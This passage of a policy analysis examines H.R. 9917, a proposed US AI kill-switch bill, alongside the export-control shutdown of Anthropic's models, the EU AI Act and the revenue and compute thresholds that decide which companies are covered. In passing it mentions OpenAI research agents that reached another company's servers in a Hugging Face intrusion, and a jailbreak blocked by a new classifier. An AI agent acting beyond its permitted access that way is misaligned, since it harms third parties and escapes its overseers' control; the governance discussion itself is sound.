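Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and new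 safeguards extremely strong.

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

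The order led to a repair, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model to do the same thing. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its side of the dispute.

### The case for clear rules

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) accepts that the legal basis for the June order was at least plausible. He mainly objects that the government had the power to switch models off but no standard for when to use it and no set procedure to follow. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. He argues that if the government is going to treat frontier models as national-security assets, Congress has to set "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic complied with the order but took much the same position, saying that the government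 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Without rules, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events were proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" of licensing and voiced suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Nobody has proved that, and the government may have been sincerely worried about the jailbreak. But it cannot show that it acted fairly without publishing its reasons for the order.

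The sponsors of H.R. 9917 use the same episode to argue for their bill. Lieu writes that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the proposed power to the government's powers over contaminated food, hazardous toys and unsafe cars. This is a good argument for some defined emergency power, but it is weaker support for this bill, because the jailbreak would probably not have been a covered incident. It killed nobody, and the model hid nothing and did what the researchers asked. The researchers may also well have been carrying out structured testing.

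H.R. 9917 also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again, so a future administration could use either that law or the bill's new power, whichever had fewer conditions. If Congress wants emergency orders to follow the bill's procedure, it should also restrict the use of export controls to shut down a hosted model.

In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticised kill-switch proposals for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use it, since it names the Secretary and the officials to consult. The bill is vaguer about what an order would shut off, and vaguer still about when one would be justified, because it defines loss of control broadly.

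Rasser proposes tighter rules, under which a permanent agency built on CAISI could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. The agency would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and the order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, an order stays in force if an official ignores a company's petition. Rasser would also match the response to the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while a grave threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

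Rasser also wants the technical finding to come from people who can test the claim. In June, a private report from one company led to restrictions on another company's product without a published independent check. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to CISA and does not mention CAISI, which has carried out more than 40 model evaluations. But CAISI has only about 30 staff, and the Commerce Secretary can remove its leaders at will. Rasser therefore calls for protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. Without them, CAISI could face the same political pressure as the officials it advises.

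Officials would also need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score low on added capability. Companies benefit from low scores, so a government using this scale would need its own testers to do the scoring.

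### How other proposals and the EU divide the power

| Power | Who decides | When | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Petition within 48 hours; court review within 60 days |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | US government; extent of its power undecided | Before release | Federal court |
| California's recommendations | The state; details left to legislation | In an emergency | Left to legislation |
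| EU AI Act | European Commission | After a breach of the rules or evidence of a systemic risk | A right to be heard; EU courts |

The Senate draft would address danger before a model is released. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

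Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, were leading the talks. By mid-September they had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block releases would have been useful in the dispute over Fable 5, because officials could have examined its safeguards before millions of people depended on it. The same power would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

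California would have to decide which official could give an emergency order. The governor could act fastest but is the most exposed to political pressure. The state's Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports under SB 53, so it might know about a problem first, though it would need technical help. SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to go to court, which is slower but leaves the decision to a judge. The independent testers in California's plan could supply the technical finding in any of these arrangements.

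The European Commission has had a power of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable models. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out.

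The EU procedure is slower than an American emergency order and gives the company more protection. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and may accept binding promises instead of imposing a measure. It must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand, although it can skip this step in urgent cases. In June, Anthropic was given neither the exact grounds nor a chance to respond beforehand.

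The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer that had to withdraw a model there would not have to stop running it in the United States or using it internally. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This raises much the same problem as H.R. 9917's testing exclusion, because the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion never went on the market. The Act's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's servers, but OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test them there.

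## Which companies the thresholds would cover

H.R. 9917 would almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and probably Microsoft and Amazon. Few other companies would qualify based on their 2025 sales. The bill applies only to a company with a covered technology, meaning an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also operate that technology or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties. The company and its affiliates (other companies under the same control) must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

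A company must meet all of these conditions to be covered. The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines a covered entity as one that "satisfies the following requirements". It uses "any of the following" where one item is enough, as in the definition of a covered incident. The Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI* correctly joins the two dollar figures with "and". Some press reports mistakenly join them with "or", which would cover many more companies.

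### How much computing $100 million buys

The bill values computing power at its market price, regardless of what the developer paid. The Secretary of Homeland Security would estimate what the same computing would cost at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. A developer such as Google, which trains models on its own chips, therefore could not avoid the threshold by citing its low internal costs.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which many developers used for their 2024 and 2025 models, rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, depending on the provider and contract length. At $3 an hour, $100 million buys 33.3 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips continuously for about 139 days.

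Most AI laws count training operations instead, meaning the individual additions and multiplications that a training run performs. Converting one measure into the other requires an estimate of how much useful work a chip does in an hour. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so each chip performed about 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $3 an hour, the threshold then works out as follows:

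33.3 million chip-hours × 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Training operations for $100 million | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | $162 million |
| $3 | 33.3 million | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | $243 million |
| $4 | 25 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | $325 million |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶ training operations. At these prices, H.R. 9917 would reach models trained with less than two-thirds as many. The gap narrows as newer chips do more work per dollar, and developers can narrow it further by using less precise arithmetic to speed up training. A developer that got two and a half times as many operations per dollar would reach 10²⁶ for about $100 million.

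The price per chip-hour that the Secretary chooses can determine whether a model is covered. Llama 3.1 405B's training run would have cost about $93 million at $3 an hour, just under the threshold, and about $123 million at $4. The bill also does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price. A model that took 40 million chip-hours to train would be a covered technology at $3 an hour, but it would no longer be covered if the price fell to $2 and the Secretary applied the new price to old models. The rule should use the price at the time of training, so that later changes in rental prices do not affect whether a model is covered.

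The word "developed" is also unclear. Before the final training run, a developer carries out many experiments and may use other models to produce training data. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its reported cost was about $6 million, but hundreds of experiments preceded the final run, and the total was probably much higher. If the Secretary counted only the final run, a developer could keep a powerful model below the threshold by doing most of the work beforehand. Counting everything would prevent this, but companies would have to decide how to divide the cost of an experiment that contributed to several models.

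The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer toward its threshold.

### Operating the technology, offering it and earning from it

A company need not have developed a model to qualify. It can instead operate "a system that incorporates such technology", as a great many businesses do when they build products on someone else's model. Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that this makes H.R. 9917 broader than the state laws, which bind only the developers of frontier models. She thinks the bill is aimed at those developers and the first layer of companies that build systems on their models. In her view, the main burden stays with the developers because an ordinary business customer cannot add the controls to the model itself.

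The company must also make the technology available to a third party through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A bank that uses a frontier model only to help its own staff would not meet this condition, even if the model saved it a lot of money.

Revenue is the hardest test to apply, because many companies bundle AI with other products. Suppose an office-software company with 5 million subscribers adds an AI assistant and raises its monthly price from $25 to $30. The extra $5 a month comes to $300 million a year, which is below the threshold, but the full subscriptions bring in $1.8 billion. The bill counts gross revenue "from such technology" and does not specify how to divide a bundle. Counting only the price increase seems closer to those words, but a company that added the assistant without raising its price would then have no AI revenue.

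The bill also leaves unclear whether the $500 million must come from a single model. Tom's Hardware describes the threshold as revenue "from a model", and the bill uses the singular too. On that reading, a developer with three models that each earned $400 million could avoid the duty. A new model would be exempt for at least the rest of the calendar year in which it went on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the bill could not have covered it before January 2027 even if it had already been law. Developers replace their models so often that some models would be withdrawn before the duty began.

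Adding up revenue from all of a company's covered models is the better reading. Federal law treats singular words as including the plural unless the context indicates otherwise, and the bill's purpose also supports this reading. But a company with a lot of money at stake could still contest it, and adding "or technologies" to the definition would remove the ambiguity.

The same question affects models that a company never sells. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI would still qualify through its commercial models, and the bill would require it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That wording does not limit the duty to the models that earned the $500 million. If the research model had used more than $100 million of computing power, the duty probably would have applied to it. OpenAI could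 argue that "technology" should mean the technology it offers to customers throughout the bill.

### Five invented companies

H.R. 9917 would not apply to a software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue if only $300 million came from covered models, because the bill counts only revenue from those models. If a subsidiary earned another $250 million from the same models, the total would be $550 million and the bill would cover the company. California's SB 53 counts all revenue, so the company would be a large frontier developer under that law with or without the subsidiary's sales, as long as it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

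Suppose a research laboratory uses $2 billion of computing power to train a model, keeps it for its own scientists and sells nothing. The laboratory has a covered technology and operates it, but does not meet the access and revenue tests. It would have no duty to keep a kill switch, even if its model were more capable than any on the market. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have covered this laboratory.

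Suppose an application company earns $600 million from a coding assistant that runs on another firm's model, and pays that firm $350 million for access. The company would probably qualify, because it operates a system that incorporates the model and offers it as a hosted service. The bill counts gross revenue, so the company cannot subtract the $350 million, which the model's developer also counts towards its own total. The company could argue that customers are paying for its own software and not for the model, but this would be difficult if the product does little without the model.

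It is less clear what the application company would then have to do. It can disconnect its own product, but it cannot stop the developer's machines. The bill requires the ability to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", and the model belongs to the developer. A sensible rule would require the application company to be able to stop its own system and cut off its users, and would leave the developer responsible for stopping the model.

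An open-weight publisher that gives its model away would probably not be covered, because it earns nothing from the downloads and a download is not much like a programmatic interface or a hosted service, both of which keep the model on the provider's machines. But the publisher would be covered if it earned $700 million by selling hosted access to the same model. A cloud company that downloaded the free weights and earned $500 million by running the model for customers would also be covered. This makes practical sense, because only the cloud company can stop the copies it runs.

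The last case is a startup that earns $20 million a month from covered models in the first half of 2027 and $60 million a month in the second. In July its annualised revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, reaches $720 million. Its actual revenue for 2027 is $480 million, so H.R. 9917 would not apply to it in 2028. If sales held steady, it would earn $720 million in 2028, and the duty would begin on 1 January 2029, eighteen months after the jump in sales.

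A firm whose actual sales for the year pass $500 million in mid-year would take on the bill's duties the following January. A company whose sales collapse in January would keep its duties until December. The bill has no grace period for a company that qualifies for the first time, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives newly qualifying developers at least 90 days before their main duties begin.

### The non-commercial exemption and the yearly update

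H.R. 9917 exempts an entity that operates a covered technology or makes it available "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This exemption appears to add little, because an organisation with $500 million in sales from a model is using it commercially. A developer that offers a free version of its chatbot but also sells a paid one would not be exempt.

The exemption would matter more if the Secretary changed the other tests in the yearly update of "covered entity" and "covered technology". The Secretary cannot use that update to extend the bill to the non-commercial users it exempts. A university with a very large research model would stay outside the bill even if the Secretary removed the revenue test.

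The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the new thresholds. The Secretary must consider several factors:

- whether the cost of compliance might unduly burden small businesses;
- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities;
- what the technology can do, how companies deploy it and how they make its weights available.

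The national-security factor would support covering the laboratory with no sales, while the small-business factor would support a higher revenue threshold. A company that lost its exemption could argue in court that the power to "update" a definition does not include the power to drop one of its tests. The first update and the first shutdown rule are also due on the same day, so a company near a threshold might not learn that it was covered until the shutdown duty was already final.

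Other legislators have kept more control. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them, with a review at least every two years. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. The final version instead has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations each year, the first by 1 January 2027. This process is slower, but it lets elected legislators decide which developers the law covers.

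### How other laws and bills draw the line

SB 1047 had no revenue test. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and some versions fine-tuned with more than $10 million of further computing. At 2025 prices, the $100 million threshold would rarely have exempted a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the efficiency Meta achieved, 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million only if an H100 rented for less than about $1.23 an hour.

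SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure and added a revenue test. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators had earlier set the revenue threshold at $100 million but raised it in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue test, and Illinois's SB 315 probably does too.

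The FRONTIER Act defines three levels of developer. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The sponsors' copy prints the figure as "10✖26", presumably a typo.) A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The revenue test counts income from any business, not only AI.

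A company must meet both financial tests to reach the higher levels. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore remain an ordinary frontier developer.

| Law or bill | Computing test | Money test | What the money test counts | Shutdown duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Over $100 million of computing power | At least $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue from covered technology | Yes |
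| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | None | Nothing | Yes |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the full duties | All revenue | No |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 | All revenue | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Probably the same as SB 53 | Probably all revenue | No |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Frontier models; CSIS gives no figure | CSIS gives no figure | Not reported by CSIS | CSIS mentions none |
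| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, over 36 months | All revenue, and AI development spending | No standing duty, but emergency orders |
| Kennedy's bill | "Advanced" models; no figure publicly reported | None publicly reported | Not publicly reported | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | None | Nothing | No standing duty, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

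The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan. The FRONTIER Act is a better guide to the thresholds they want, because it came later and is an actual bill.

Some bills have tried to cover cheaper models. CSIS reports that Michigan's H.B. 4668 would apply to a model that used more than $5 million of computing power if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on computing for models over the previous year. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers, if they cost $5 million or more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill became law.

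Kennedy's threshold matters most to small companies, because without a figure the word "advanced" could cover a startup with a few customers. The Express Tribune reports that in the September debate, Rand Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could cause more delay.

### Who could receive an order under the FRONTIER Act

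The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require any developer to keep a kill switch. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The power would cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and would include training and internal use. A laboratory with no sales could therefore receive an order under this bill, although H.R. 9917 would not apply to it.

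An order would also apply to the developer's affiliates and to anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer on the activity it restricted. A cloud company that kept running a suspended model for the developer would probably be covered. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its answers.

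These orders have more limits than those in H.R. 9917. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new findings. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic in June.

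The FRONTIER Act would require large developers, but not smaller frontier developers, to publish a plan for responding to serious incidents, and it would not require either group to show that it could stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could therefore order a small laboratory to suspend a model that it had never prepared to shut down. Combining the act's wider coverage with H.R. 9917's standing duty would fix this.

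### Companies H.R. 9917 would probably cover

The leading developers easily pass the computing test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and developers have since used far more computing power. For most companies, coverage would depend on revenue. If the bill became law in December 2026, the revenue test would initially use figures for 2025, then switch to those for 2026 on 1 January 2027.

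| Company | Revenue evidence | Would H.R. 9917 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue above $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026 | Almost certainly |
| Google | More than $400 billion for its parent company in 2025; no separate figure for Gemini | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | AI business at an annualised $13 billion in January 2025 | Probably |
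| Amazon | AI business worth billions of dollars a year in 2025 | Probably |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 | Probably not on 2025 sales; uncertain for 2026 |
| Meta | About $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising | Uncertain |
| Anysphere | Annualised revenue above $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion in November 2025 | Uncertain |

OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the $500 million threshold, even though annualised figures can mislead, as the startup example showed. If Anthropic's sales had stayed at their August level, it would have taken in about $1.7 billion between September and December 2025, more than three times the threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, did not report Gemini's revenue separately for 2025. About 2.1 million people paying $20 a month for a year would bring in $500 million, and Google also sells Gemini to businesses,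 so it very likely earned more than that from Gemini.

Microsoft and Amazon would qualify mainly as operators and sellers of other companies' models. Many of Microsoft's AI products run on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. Both companies also rent out chips. That income probably would not count as revenue from a covered technology, but their totals are so large that both would probably still exceed $500 million without it.

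The difference between AI revenue and total revenue matters most for xAI, which develops the Grok models. Bloomberg reported that xAI had $107 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, a rate below $500 million a year. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. Under SB 53, SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts towards the threshold, so xAI is a large frontier developer in California. Under H.R. 9917, only the revenue SpaceX and its affiliates get from the models would count.

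Meta offers its AI assistant to the public for free and earns nearly all its money from advertisers. It might have billions of dollars in revenue "from such technology" if a covered model helps choose which advertisements people see, but very little if only direct payments for the model count. The Secretary would have to decide this in the first rule, because the decision could determine whether one of the world's largest AI developers is covered.

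Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, resembles the hypothetical application company. Its annualised revenue doubled between June and November 2025, which suggests actual sales of about $500 million for the year. It built much of its business on models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the bill could apply to a company that controlled few of the models it sold.

CSIS produced a shorter list for the state laws. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, it counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that in practice SB 53 would cover only those two developers. That count is probably too low, because companies often keep secret how much computing power they used to train their newest models. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently expected to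 be covered. Epoch also listed around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the larger of these could meet H.R. 9917's computing test.

H.R. 9917 has no nationality test, and it does not limit the $500 million threshold to sales in the United States. A Chinese developer such as Alibaba could therefore qualify on its worldwide sales. The department would find it much harder to inspect data centres or collect a fine if the company had little business in America.

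## Why lawmakers use revenue, and what other measures would catch

Lawmakers use revenue thresholds mainly to exempt small companies from safety laws, and a threshold of $500 million does that well. Reed Smith lawyer Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that the figure in H.R. 9917 is "very, very high" and should ease the worry that the bill will reach ordinary businesses that use AI. But revenue measures what a company sold last year, and a model can be dangerous before anyone has paid for it.

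### The case for counting revenue

Complying with a safety law has fixed costs. A start-up with 20 employees has to read the same statute and answer the same inspectors as a company with 20,000. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued in a letter supporting California's SB 53 that smaller companies should not carry unnecessary burdens because they are less likely to develop powerful models. A revenue test also leaves out most academic researchers, who sell little or nothing.

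Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford and to how many people depend on its models. A company that earns $500 million from a model can pay engineers to build a switch, and it probably has so many customers that one fault could do damage in many places. Low revenue is a less reliable guide, because a laboratory that sells nothing can still afford a switch if it has billions of dollars from investors.

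Accountants already audit revenue at listed companies, so a regulator can apply a revenue test without knowing how a developer trained its models. This helps under SB 53, which counts a company's total revenue. It helps much less under H.R. 9917, which counts revenue from a covered technology, because ordinary accounts do not report that revenue separately.

A revenue threshold stays useful longer than a compute threshold because cheaper training does not change what a company earned. At $3 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ training operations cost roughly $243 million in 2025. If the cost halved every two years, the same training would cost about $30 million in 2031, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply to many companies that legislators did not intend to cover. Dangerous models can fall below a threshold set in dollars of computing power, like the $100 million in H.R. 9917, because the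 same money buys a more capable model each year. Inflation slowly lowers the real value of any threshold set in dollars, including revenue.

### How SB 53 arrived at $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue test. In early July 2025 it applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, explains that this was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and notes that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law. Anthropic's revenue was already well above $100 million.

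The committee presented the change as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group, the experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's report supported the committee's doubts about compute but not its choice of revenue. The experts concluded that training compute might work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look. But they also warned against thresholds based on general characteristics of a company. They wrote that small developers could build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company-wide threshold could also bring in a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

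By September the threshold had risen to $500 million from $100 million, a figure that came from a company the law would regulate. The increase was a political compromise, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among several changes intended to "address opposition concerns". Neither of the committee's analyses contains an estimate of how much danger a company's models pose at either level of revenue.

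The increase did not satisfy the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and they quoted the Working Group's warning about DeepSeek. These groups represent large technology companies, which have an interest in a law that also binds their smaller rivals, but that interest does not make the argument wrong.

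Legislators knew about this gap. The July text, which Bennett reproduces, includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. If the attorney general concluded that such a risk had appeared, the bill would have required a report to the legislature, but the attorney general could not alone have extended the law to those companies. The September version dropped this procedure, but it gave every frontier developer some basic duties regardless of revenue and reserved the full set for the large ones.

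### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for deciding coverage by company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, they argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as businesses instead of to particular models or uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banking with medicine. Regulators can examine a drug before it goes on sale, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep modifying their models, combining them and connecting them to new tools. Some dangers also come from elsewhere in the company, such as poor vetting of employees who could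 sabotage its safety systems.

This approach partly suits a shutdown duty, because a company that must be able to stop everything it runs does not have to work out whether a fine-tuned version counts as a separate model. An emergency order would still have to specify what to stop.

The paper's sample statute, however, is based on spending rather than revenue. It covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, so it could cover a laboratory with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed design, in which training one very large model would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law.

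One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such arrangements, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that only a few companies are at the frontier, so any attempt would be obvious.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They say the leading developers would still need special rules in that case, but concede that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. The Working Group had raised much the same problem a few weeks earlier, using DeepSeek as an example.

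How serious the concession is depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help the public and the government learn about new risks, which will usually appear first at the leading companies, so a law with that purpose can still work if it misses the followers. A kill-switch law is supposed to stop harm, which older or cheaper models can also cause, so missing the followers is a more serious gap.

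### How well revenue tracks danger

Anthropic's own growth shows how far revenue can lag behind capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that annualised revenue rose from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, actual revenue for the year was:

($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $391 million

If H.R. 9917's revenue test had been in force, Anthropic would probably have been exempt throughout 2025. That May, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's duty to have a kill switch would have begun about seven months after that release.

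xAI is another poor fit. It developed two of the three models that Epoch AI listed above 10²⁶ training operations, but its 2025 sales were probably too low for H.R. 9917 to apply.

Some laboratories have no sales. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion when it had no product. Nobody outside the company knows how capable its models were. A revenue test would exempt the company however capable its models became, as long as it kept them for its own use. Internal models at a company like OpenAI are a smaller gap, because its commercial sales bring it under the bill anyway.

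A revenue threshold can also miss developers of cheap but capable models. DeepSeek had earned very little from its models by January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by about three months on average since 2023. That estimate predates the models of 2026 and relies on benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of a model tuned for the tests. But even if the true gap were three times as long, an open-weight model could match a leading one before the leading model had completed a calendar year of sales. Covering the open-weight model's developer would do only limited good, since nobody can recall published weights, but it would at least require the developer to be able to stop the copies it hosts itself.

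Corporate structure can also affect which companies are covered, even when no one is trying to avoid the law. H.R. 9917 adds up the revenue of affiliates, but business partners are often independent. Suppose a developer licenses its model to two unrelated resellers for $200 million each, and each reseller earns $450 million from customers. Customers spend $900 million on the model, but the developer earns $400 million and neither reseller reaches $500 million, so the bill covers none of them. The methods that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would not change this, because the companies really are separate.

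All these errors exempt a company whose model may be dangerous. H.R. 9917 is less likely to cover a company whose models are harmless, because the company must also have a model that took more than $100 million of computing power.

### Training compute

An earlier version of SB 53 listed factors for the attorney general to weigh when redefining a large developer, including how early a developer could know whether the law applied to it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These are good criteria for any threshold. Revenue does badly on the first because a company does not know its total until the year is over.

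Training compute is a much better measure. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can know before starting one that they will need a switch. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, since they cannot afford a run that large.

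Training compute has become a weaker predictor of a model's abilities, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performs better when it has more computing power to work through a question, and a measure of training compute leaves that out. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They also ask whether dozens of small models working together as agents are less dangerous than one large model. Caputo (2025) likewise writes that regulators could once roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used in its initial training, and warns that this basis for regulation was disappearing.

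Compute has also become harder to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that doesn't help. A law has to specify whether the compute used in each case counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan think states would answer differently and companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, so regulators would end up auditing training records at considerable expense.

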